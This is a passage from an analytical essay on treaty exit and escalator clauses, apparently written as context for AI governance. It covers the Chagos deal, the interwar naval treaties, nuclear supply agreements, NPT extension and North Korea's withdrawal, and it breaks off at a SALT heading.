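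Mauritius can end the treaty early only if Britain fails to pay or if there is a serious threat to Mauritius's "supreme national interests". Unlike arms-control treaties with similar wording, this one defines such a threat narrowly, as an armed attack or threat of attack by Britain on Mauritius, or an attack on Mauritius coming directly from the base. Britain can contest a claim that one of these grounds exists, first in a joint commission and then before arbitrators, but the treaty ends if Britain does nothing.

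The drafters also tried to leave fewer matters unsettled than their predecessors had. An annex gives Britain unrestricted control over weapons, communications, access and much else on the island, which supports Spruyt's prediction that renegotiation makes contracts more complete. Mauritius keeps all rights that it has not granted, so it formally holds the residual rights. But it has granted all the rights that Britain "requires" for the long-term operation of the base, a phrase broad enough to cover most unforeseen military uses. Bagheri gives nuclear weapons as an example. Mauritius belongs to the treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, but would have minimal authority over what American forces bring to the island.

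In return Britain would pay £165 million a year for three years and £120 million a year after that, according to Lynch's *Andy Burnham wants progress on Chagos Islands stalemate ‘by the end of*. allAfrica's *Why the Chagos Islands Deal Is Delayed* repeats the British government's estimate of about £3.4 billion in total, while the Conservative opposition puts the total at £35 billion. The figures differ mostly because the government gives less weight to payments in the distant future, while the opposition adds up the payments without allowing for inflation.

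The treaty is not yet in force. Each government must first notify the other that it has completed its domestic procedures, and Britain has not done so. A bill to implement the treaty went through the House of Commons in October 2025 and the Lords in January 2026, as Westminster Brief's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* records, but the two houses still had to agree on its final wording. By then President Trump had called the treaty "an act of great stupidity", although his administration had welcomed it in 2025. allAfrica's *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* attributes the change to quarrels over Greenland and to Britain's refusal to let American forces use the island for offensive operations against Iran.

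The United States is not a party to the treaty, but the 1966 notes gave it leverage over the outcome. Opponents argue that ratification would breach the notes, which provide for the islands to remain under British sovereignty. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) argues that this misreads the notes' intent and context. The British government has avoided testing the point by treating American consent as necessary. The minister Stephen Doughty told the Commons on 13 April that Britain had to update the notes before it could ratify the treaty (Hansard, *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill*, 2026). Officials on both sides had finished a text, but the change in Trump's position had made political agreement on it impossible, and the bill then ran out of time.

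*What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (Melley, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, confirmed in September that Britain "can't go ahead without American support". On 27 October the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, acknowledged that Washington would not approve the existing terms, according to allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam réclame des avancées concrètes d'ici décembre* (2026). Meanwhile, Britain still holds the Chagos and pays no rent under the treaty. Mauritius has a court opinion and a signed treaty, but it cannot force Britain to leave, and it had already promised the most valuable thing it had to offer, its support for the base's continued operation.

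Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, met his Mauritian counterpart, Navin Ramgoolam, in early November, and they agreed to draw up a shared plan for the Chagos Archipelago by the end of 2026 (The Rio Times, *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan*, 2026). Burnham has suggested borrowing from a recent arrangement over Greenland, under which the United States gained more military control while Denmark kept sovereignty. Mauritius's foreign minister, Dhananjay Ramful, told ANI on 27 November that his government would have to decide on another course of action if no plan emerged in December (*Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal*, 2026).

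## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and their escalator clauses

A limit on weapons can fail because the parties may fall behind a state outside it that builds without restriction. The naval powers of the 1930s tried to deal with this through escalator clauses, which let the parties exceed a limit if a rival did, much as OpenAI's policy lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival does. They wrote these clauses into the London treaties of 1930 and 1936, which built on the Washington treaty of 1922.

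### The Washington Treaty of 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships faster than they could comfortably pay for them. On 6 February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the limits for capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The first three figures stand in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and none could carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre. (These are "standard" tonnages, which leave out the weight of fuel.)

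The three largest navies also gave up ships they already had. The American list for scrapping included thirteen that were still under construction, two of which the United States later finished as aircraft carriers. The navies had six months to disable the first ships on their lists and eighteen to finish disposing of them. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start a new capital ship for ten years. A government that changed its mind would have needed several years to build replacements from scratch.

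Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the smaller share because the limits would also shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. Article XIX offered Japan further security by barring the United States and Britain from building new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. Japan accepted a similar restriction on its own islands.

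Article XXIII kept the Washington Naval Treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. If no party gave notice of termination by the end of 1934, the treaty would continue until two years after one did. One party's notice would end the treaty for all five, so no party would remain bound by limits that another had escaped.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on schedule. The formal note, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), cites Article XXIII and gives no reason, as the article did not require one. The Japanese ambassador, Saito, explained separately in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to discontinue the ratios and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, expressed regret in *Press Release Issued by the Department of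 State, December 29, 1934* (1934) but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

The two years' notice gave the other powers time to negotiate a replacement. It restrained Japan less, because the treaty limited the building of ships but not their design. Japanese designers had begun work in 1934 on battleships far larger than the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons.

### Article 21 of the London Treaty of 1930

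The Washington Treaty limited the size of individual cruisers but not the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could have, so the navies shifted their competition to these classes. On 22 April 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on the total tonnage of each in Part III of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps). France and Italy signed the treaty but did not join Part III. Part III set these limits, in tons:

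| Class (year of treaty) | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | no limit | no limit |
| Other cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | no limit | no limit |
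| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | no limit | no limit |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | no limit | no limit |

The gaps on the right mattered most to Britain, which had to plan for the French and Italian fleets as well as the Japanese. Article 21 addressed this danger by letting a party add tonnage if, "in the opinion of that Party", "new construction of any Power" outside Part III materially affected its security. The party had to tell the other two how many tons it would add, in which classes and why. It could then go ahead at once, since the article set no waiting period and required no consent. The others could each make a "proportionate increase" in the same classes.

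A party that wanted more ships decided for itself whether the escalator clause justified them, and the main check on abuse was the other parties' right to make a proportionate increase. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers, or 27 per cent of its destroyer limit. The same percentage of Japan's limit is about 28,000 tons. If both took their full increase, Britain would have 190,000 tons and Japan about 133,600, leaving the ratio unchanged. Britain could therefore improve its position relative to a country outside the treaty, but not relative to treaty partners that matched its increase.

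The wording still left room for argument. In 1930 American officials disagreed about whether the United States could answer another party's extra light cruisers with heavy ones. In 1936 Japan wanted to use some of its extra destroyer tonnage for submarines, and the United States objected. Japan then itself invoked Article 21 to keep 15,000 tons of over-age submarines, according to *NAVAL FREEDOM*, a report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past. In a statement published by the Office of the Historian, the American government welcomed this solution and did not question Japan's right to be "sole judge" of its need.

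When Britain kept five cruisers under the same article, Japan kept one, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima*, as Saito informed Washington. All these ships were old, and the limits were about to expire anyway. The article was never tested by a large programme of new ships.

### The London Treaty of 1936

Japan left the next London conference in January 1936, after the other powers refused it equality. On 25 March, the United States, France, Britain and several members of the British Commonwealth signed a treaty without it that dropped the limits on total tonnage. According to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, they kept limits on the size and guns of each ship. The treaty also required each party to send the others its annual programme and the particulars of every major ship, and then wait four months before laying the keel. There were no inspections. The treaty was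 to remain in force until 31 December 1942 and had no withdrawal clause, so a party could lawfully escape a limit only through the exceptions in the text.

Article 4 of the 1936 London Naval Treaty limited the guns of capital ships to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any party to the Washington Treaty failed to accept it before the new treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Nobody had to certify that this condition was met, because everyone would know whether an acceptance had arrived. Japan declined on 27 March, as the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the Commons (Hansard, 1937). Japan was outside the new treaty, but its refusal raised the limit for the states inside it. Failing to reply would have had the same effect.

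The rule penalised the party that built first. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, Britain planned in January 1936 to lay down ten battleships by 1940–41. It had to start the first two, with 14-inch guns, on 1 January 1937, before it knew Japan's answer. The United States started its new ships later and gave them 16-inch guns.

Article 25 applied if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the treaty's limits on size or armament. Each party could then depart from the limits "if, and to the extent to which, he considers such departures necessary" for national security. A party that intended to do so had to notify the others of exactly what it proposed and why, and all the parties had to consult to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the earliest notice, every party was free to exceed the limits for the rest of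 the treaty's term, unless they had agreed otherwise.

Compared with Article 21, this clause had a waiting period and a more exact trigger. A party could invoke it only if a ship above the limits existed or had at least been authorised, not merely because it thought foreign building was dangerous. But the drafters named nobody to confirm that the ship existed, and a state outside the treaty owed the parties no information. Papers Past's *NAVAL ARMAMENT PROGRAMMES* records that in June 1937 the First Lord of the Admiralty, Alfred Duff Cooper, told the Commons that Britain and Japan would exchange none.

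### Yamato and the problem of proof

On 4 November 1937 Japan laid the keel of the battleship *Yamato* at Kure. The ship would displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18.1-inch guns, and Japan took elaborate measures to hide it and its sister ship, *Musashi*. Building *Yamato* broke no treaty, because the limits Japan had accepted had expired ten months earlier.

Other governments had only rumours. In Hansard (1938) Eden referred to "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or planning ships above the limits, and Time gave a figure of 46,000 tons. On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for assurances. The British note (Manawatu Standard, *TEXT OF NOTES*, 1938) set a deadline of 20 February. If Japan did not reply, or replied without the requested information, Britain would have to assume that Japan was exceeding the limits. Japan refused to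 provide the information or to discuss future limits (Hansard, 1938).

Hull doubted that a refusal was enough. On 8 March he telegraphed London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship that would satisfy Article 25 (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). *Yamato* had then been under construction for four months. Hull preferred Article 26, which let a party respond to other changes of circumstances that in its own opinion affected its security. Article 26 was easier to invoke but offered less, since on its plain wording it released a party only from its declared programme for the year, not from the limits on size and guns.

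Hull soon agreed to use Article 25 if the other parties wished. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed giving Japan's silence as the reason, because it left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports. Britain made the same argument in its note invoking the clause, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*.

Article 25 had no default rule for an outsider that refused to answer, so the parties in effect added one by treating refusal as a breach of the limits. They were right that Japan was exceeding the limits, but its refusal was weak evidence of this. Japanese naval circles said at the time that a country with an inferior navy needed secrecy, so Japan might have refused even if its ships were of ordinary size. The parties also had little idea how large the ships were, as even the rumoured 46,000 tons was far too low.

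Checking was little better among states that had accepted limits, because foreign observers could count battleships fairly easily but could not measure their tonnage. Italy began the battleship *Littorio* in 1934, while the Washington Treaty was in force, and the finished ship displaced about 40,000 tons. Germany, which had a separate naval agreement with Britain, reported *Bismarck* as a 35,000-ton ship, but it displaced more than 41,000 tons.

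### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

Britain and the United States gave notice at the end of March 1938, which started the three months of consultation. France declared that it would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. The United States wanted no new ceiling on ship size or guns. According to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*, the French delegate said at a meeting in London on 12 April that having no ceiling would encourage more building in Europe. Admiral Lord Chatfield and his British colleagues argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. Britain's agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union also required it to announce a definite programme.

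The three governments signed a protocol on 30 June, as the consultation period ran out, that raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. In Hansard (1938), Duff Cooper told the Commons that the new tonnage was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the three could agree on. Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present, and hoped that the other European navies would do the same. Britain also signed a similar protocol with Germany on 30 June, and Italy acceded to the main one on 2 December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

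Nothing provided for lowering the limit again if Japan cancelled its ships. The 1936 treaty counted a capital ship as over-age only after 26 years, while the treaty had four and a half years left. No state was likely to scrap a new battleship early, so an escalator clause of this kind raises limits without lowering them again.

### Did the clauses preserve the agreements?

The clauses may have kept states inside agreements that they would otherwise have refused or abandoned. Article 21 fits this reading fairly well. Without it, Britain would have taken a considerable risk by accepting fixed totals while France and Italy had none. When Britain used the article, the increases were small and its partners kept roughly to their proportions. For 1938, the best evidence is that the United States, which had wanted no ceiling, waited the full three months and accepted one. Britain also kept to its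 lower figure in planning its next battleships, the *Lion* class, and Italy joined a system it had previously stayed out of.

The other reading is that the clauses gave an arms race a legal form. The British had feared something similar, and a 1937 State Department telegram describes their plan to warn Japan that using the escalator clause could "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". After Japan's refusal in February 1938, officials in Washington were already speaking of a "blue sky" building race, according to Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED*. Because the 1936 treaty did not limit the number of ships, Congress could approve a 20 per cent increase in the American navy that May without using an exception.

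How far the new ceiling restrained anyone depends on what the United States would have built without it. The American navy designed its *Iowa* class to 45,000 tons, but the Panama Canal's locks, 110 feet wide, already discouraged anything much larger. The navy settled on ships of about 60,000 tons, too wide for those locks, only after war had begun in Europe and Congress had authorised larger locks. The ceiling may have had some effect, but that effect is hard to separate from the canal's.

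The clause did not start the competition in size, however. Japanese naval circles claimed in April 1938 that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others did, but *Yamato* had already been under construction since the previous November. The evidence supports the first reading for relations among the parties, who kept consulting and kept a common limit. It supports the second for their competition with Japan, because no clause could restrain a country that had rejected the treaty. Even among the states that accepted the new limit, the restraint was brief. Hitler renounced Germany's naval agreement with Britain in April 1939, ten months after the two countries had signed their protocol, and Article 24 of the 1936 treaty allowed its parties to suspend their remaining obligations when war began in September.

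## Nuclear technology supplied on conditions, and the term of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The naval treaties had no inspectors, so other governments had to infer the size of *Yamato* from Japan's refusal to discuss it. After 1945 the countries that sold nuclear technology asked buyers for more verification. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in bombs, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that states receive civil nuclear technology if they used it peacefully and let outsiders verify this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which does the verification, opened in Vienna in 1957.

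The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, made this bargain general. It required the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties gave up nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspection, and in return kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The text does not mention enrichment, so governments still argue over whether the right includes it, as Iran claims.

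### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons keeps accounts of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. At each plant, the operator adds deliveries to the opening stock, subtracts shipments, and compares the result with the amount actually there. If a plant opens the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships 380, it should hold 120. If the operator finds only 118, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for.

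A small discrepancy may be only a measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. A large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, may handle 8,000 kilograms a year, and an error of 1 per cent on that flow is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore supplement the operator's records with their own checks. They seal containers so that they can tell later whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras where fuel moves. They also visit to count fuel assemblies, take samples and compare the records with their own measurements. These measures are meant to reveal a theft early enough for other governments to react, but they do not physically prevent it.

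IAEA inspectors establish the facts, but the agency's board, made up of 35 states, decides whether a country has broken its agreement with the agency. The board can then report the breach to the UN Security Council.

Accounts of nuclear material are of little use against a state that hides a programme. In the early 1990s inspectors learned that Iraq had secretly pursued a bomb alongside its declared activities, and they found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the safeguards agreement. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, the protocol lets inspectors visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. They can also inspect at short notice, take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared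 work, and request access to undeclared sites. The protocol is in force in 144 states and in Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community.

### The terms of American supply

Some suppliers add conditions of their own. The United States may export reactors and reactor fuel only to countries with which it has an agreement under Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, known as a 123 agreement. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists the nine guarantees that the law normally requires. A partner may not use what it receives for any nuclear explosive or other military purpose, and it needs American consent before enriching, reprocessing or passing on the material. If a partner without nuclear weapons tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards, the United States has a right of return, which allows it to demand back the material and equipment and any plutonium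 that the partner has made with them.

A separate section of the law requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to such a state if the president determines that the state has tested a nuclear device since March 1978 or materially violated its safeguards. The president can also waive the cut-off if stopping exports would seriously harm American security or non-proliferation aims. Congress can block the waiver only by passing a joint resolution within 60 days of continuous session.

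Most 123 agreements run for 30 years, but their default rules differ, as these examples from Kerr and Nikitin show.

| Partner | End of current or initial term | If the parties do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | October 2027 | The agreement ends |
| South Korea | November 2035 | It renews for five years at a time |
| United Arab Emirates | December 2039 | It ends, and a new agreement must go to Congress |
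| India | December 2048 | It renews for ten years at a time |
| Japan | July 2018 | It stays in force until a party ends it |
| Taiwan | None | It continues |

Safeguards on whatever the United States has supplied must continue permanently. If an agreement expires, new sales stop, but the customer must still keep the material it already received under inspection.

### India's peaceful explosion

India's case did much to shape these rules. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water that the reactor needed to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium. India promised to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only", a phrase Abraham and Ramana quote from the Canadian agreement, and made a similar promise about the heavy water. But the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*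 points out that no international inspector checked CIRUS.

India's promise of peaceful use did not settle whether an explosion could be peaceful. The question seemed less strange then than it does now, because American engineers were studying how to dig harbours with nuclear blasts. Documents from the National Security Archive show that signs of Indian work on a device unsettled Canada in 1968, and that India insisted on its freedom to use the technology for "any peaceful purposes", including explosions. According to *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable of 18 May 1974 (Schneider, 1974), the United States told India in 1970 that it did not accept this reading. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it peaceful. Each government had interpreted the condition for itself, and India could act on its interpretation because it already had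 the plutonium.

Canada cut off virtually all nuclear assistance to India, according to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*. The United States moved more slowly because it had promised fuel for two American reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. India had chosen these partly safeguarded reactors over a French offer without safeguards because the US Export-Import Bank lent it the money on good terms, according to the Wilson Center. The 1963 agreement covered fuel for 30 years. But in 1978 Congress required customers that were not recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India refused, arguing that a new American law could not change an existing contract.

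In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license two fuel shipments to India. President Carter overruled it, and the Senate upheld his decision by 48 votes to 46. One of his concerns was that India might treat a cut-off as a breach of contract and end the safeguards at Tarapur, where spent American fuel contained plutonium. The fuel already delivered thus gave India some leverage against an American threat to withhold more. The two governments settled the matter in 1982 by letting France supply the fuel, with the safeguards still in place. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), an Indian commentary, still complains that American action left the plant "high and dry".

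Supplier controls delayed India's weapons programme but did not end it. The Wisconsin Project notes that a finished reactor at Madras stood idle for two years in the early 1980s because India did not have enough heavy water of its own, and importing it would have meant restricting the reactor to peaceful use. India learned to make enough heavy water itself, and tested weapons again in 1998.

By 2005 the United States wanted India as a strategic partner. The Hyde Act of December 2006 allowed an exemption from the requirement for safeguards on all Indian nuclear activities, and a new 123 agreement took effect two years later. India opened its civil reactors to inspection but not its military ones.

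According to IDSA's *India and the US-India Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, the right of return was among the hardest points to negotiate. Under Article 14, either party may end the agreement on a year's notice, and the United States may then demand its material back. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India*, which supported the deal, considered this right important in case India conducted another nuclear test. But the article does not mention a test. Before ending cooperation, the parties must consider whether the action in dispute was a response to a change in security or to similar action by another state. India could cite this provision if Pakistan or China tested first. The United States must also pay the market value of anything it removes.

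In Article 5 of the agreement, the United States also committed to create conditions for India's "assured and full access" to reactor fuel and to support a fuel reserve large enough to last the reactors' lifetime ("The World and Japan" Database, 2007). Chellaney (2007), in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released*, objected that this assurance was worth little as long as the United States could end the agreement at will.

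### Why material is easier to withhold than to recover

There is no well-documented case of the United States formally invoking its right of return against a state that had broken its conditions. Canada did not get the CIRUS reactor back from India either, and it ran until 2010. The right of return in the 2008 US-India agreement would give the United States little to reclaim, because no US company has sold India a reactor under the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association.

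Suppliers have recovered nuclear material when the holder cooperated. Taiwan, which depended on American military support, closed a Canadian-built research reactor in 1988 under American pressure and gave up its heavy water. Many countries have also voluntarily returned highly enriched fuel from research reactors.

A supplier can withhold nuclear fuel by refusing an export licence, but recovering fuel it has already delivered is extremely difficult without the other state's cooperation. That state has to open the site, load the intensely radioactive fuel into shielded casks and let the ship leave. A government that has just tested a bomb has little reason to help, and may already have extracted and hidden the plutonium. The supplier could attack the site, but would risk a war and a release of radiation. It cannot recover what the other state's engineers have learned.

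Withholding fuel works only while the customer needs the next delivery. A cut-off causes a shortage only if the customer's stock runs out before it finds another supplier. A customer with one year's stock that needs three years to find a supplier loses two years of electricity, while one with a lifetime reserve loses nothing. This is why Congress stated in the Hyde Act that India's reserve should match reasonable operating needs. A cut-off can also encourage self-sufficiency. When the United States stopped fuelling South Africa's research reactor in the 1970s, South Africa enriched its own uranium for it. Unlike a reactor, an exported AI chip needs no refuelling, so it keeps working after a cut-off unless its maker has built in a way to disable it.

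### Saudi Arabia, South Korea and enrichment

Enrichment is the most disputed part of new supply agreements because knowledge cannot be returned. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, with a term of about 30 years. According to the Arms Control Association, which has reviewed the text, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments consent in writing after a two-year joint study. A plant with American technology could at first enrich to no more than 5 per cent, the usual level for power reactors. After another study, the limit could rise to 20 per cent, by which point most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade is done.

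On paper, the default favours the United States, since nothing happens without its signature. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, notes that the United States has no obligation to supply sensitive technology, and doubts that the study could justify a Saudi plant soon. But two side letters remain secret. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. If the report is correct, the American refusal would have an end date, and Saudi Arabia would gain by waiting.

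One proposal is a "black box" enrichment plant, which Americans would build and run on Saudi soil without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The Arms Control Association warns that information could leak and that Saudi Arabia could seize the plant if relations broke down. The risk of seizure resembles the one at Sevastopol, except that here the host would take the tenant's property. Saudi Arabia might want the plant if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, since the Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that his country would then develop its own as soon as possible.

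Saudi Arabia has not accepted the Additional Protocol. Instead, the IAEA would carry out extra inspections at sites involved in cooperation with the United States, but apparently not at undeclared sites elsewhere. The administration considers this sufficient. Its supporters also argue that without a deal the Saudis would turn to Russia or China, which set fewer conditions. That is plausible for reactors, but Menton finds little sign that either country wants to sell enrichment technology.

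She also reports that the United Arab Emirates, which gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 123 agreement, may seek to revise it if the United States gives a neighbour more generous terms. This works like an escalator clause, except that the trigger is a neighbour's better terms rather than foreign shipbuilding.

The US-Saudi agreement enters into force unless Congress blocks it within 90 days of continuous session, and opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, as Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) notes. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, forecast that it would enter into force later that month. President Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and so recognising Israel, though the text contains no such condition. Congress can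 also delay supply after an agreement takes effect. It approved an agreement with China in 1985 but barred export licences until the president certified China's peaceful use, which first happened in 1998.

South Korea already has a large nuclear industry and wants fewer restrictions on it. Under its 2015 agreement with the United States, it needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel that the agreement covers. Trump dropped the long-standing US opposition to Korean enrichment in November 2025, and talks on the terms opened in June 2026. A second round was due in July but had no date by October, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). A Korean minister described the security questions as closely linked to his country's promised investments in the United States. The United States can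 therefore use its power of consent to bargain over matters unrelated to proliferation.

South Korea also plans nuclear-powered submarines. Cho explains in *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards* that Article 14 of the country's safeguards agreement allows normal safeguards on the submarines' fuel to be suspended temporarily. In November, China argued that the IAEA's board and all its member states should decide how to monitor the fuel. The United States replied that the agency's staff could negotiate an arrangement and then submit it to the board.

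### How the treaty's term became indefinite

The NPT began with a limited term. Its American and Soviet drafters wanted it to last indefinitely, but Italy, West Germany and others did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever without knowing how technology and their alliances would develop. In Koremenos's account, this kind of uncertainty leads states to prefer finite terms. Under the compromise in Article X, a conference would meet after 25 years to decide by majority whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The article had no rule for what would happen if the conference failed to decide.

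The conference on extending the treaty met in New York in April and May 1995. The United States, Russia and their allies wanted an indefinite extension, while Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred successive 25-year periods, which would have given them repeated chances to demand disarmament. Canada collected signatures from more than half the parties in support of an indefinite extension. On 11 May the conference adopted the indefinite extension without a vote, along with other decisions that its president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, had put together with the help of South African proposals.

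In return, the states without nuclear weapons received a stronger five-yearly review process and a set of disarmament principles. The principles called for a treaty by 1996 banning nuclear tests, early negotiations to end the production of material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. Arab states, concerned about Israel's nuclear weapons, obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

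Governments finished negotiating the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. They have not negotiated a treaty banning the production of material for bombs, and the Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Review conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. These failures do not affect the duration of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the parties did not make its 1995 extension depend on the promises that accompanied it.

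The states without nuclear weapons gave up only some of their leverage in 1995, when the treaty was extended indefinitely. The end date had done little to restrain the nuclear powers. Between 1970 and 1986 the world's stock of warheads grew from about 38,000 to about 70,000, and the steep decline that followed owed more to the end of the Cold War than to the approaching conference. The threat to let the treaty lapse was also weak, since most of the states without weapons would have suffered if their neighbours had become free to build bombs. They gained influence as the deadline approached, and used it to obtain promises that they could not enforce. If the treaty had instead been renewed for successive fixed terms, they could have asked again in 2020, at some risk to the treaty. They can still apply pressure in other ways, such as refusing the Additional Protocol, and in 2017 many of them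 adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright.

### North Korea's two withdrawals

Parties can still withdraw from the treaty even though its term is indefinite. Article X also contains the usual arms-control withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice.

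North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. Their samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal, citing American military exercises with South Korea and alleged bias at the agency. The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's depositaries, questioned whether these were the kind of extraordinary events that the treaty requires for withdrawal. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea agreed with the United States to suspend it.

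In 1994 North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. Other countries knew within days, but the monitoring equipment could only alert them. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was ending the suspension of its original withdrawal notice and would leave the treaty the next day, because only one day of the notice period remained.

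The NPT has no provision for suspending a notice of withdrawal. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, and if North Korea's 1993 suspension amounted to a revocation, it had to give notice again and could not leave before 10 April 2003. Some governments also objected to its reasons, or to the idea that a state could escape the consequences of a violation by leaving. The parties have never ruled on whether the withdrawal was valid, and for years the chairs of their meetings took custody of North Korea's nameplate. The validity of the notice matters more than the date, because North Korea first tested a bomb in October 2006, long after even the later date. The Security Council then demanded that it retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty.

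North Korea itself built the reactor that made its plutonium, so no supplier could demand the reactor back. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged nuclear exporters to require a right to take back what they had supplied if the customer withdraws from its safeguards agreement or the IAEA finds it in breach. Without such a condition, a state could import a reactor under a promise of peaceful use, leave the NPT with three months' notice and keep the reactor.

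## Strategic arms treaties with end dates: from SALT I to New START

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, but most agreements limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons have had end dates. Several expired before the two governments had finished a replacement, and sometimes both sides kept observing the limits with no legal duty to do so. On-site inspections never continued after an agreement expired, because inspectors cannot enter a missile base without the host's permission.

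### SALT I and SALT II

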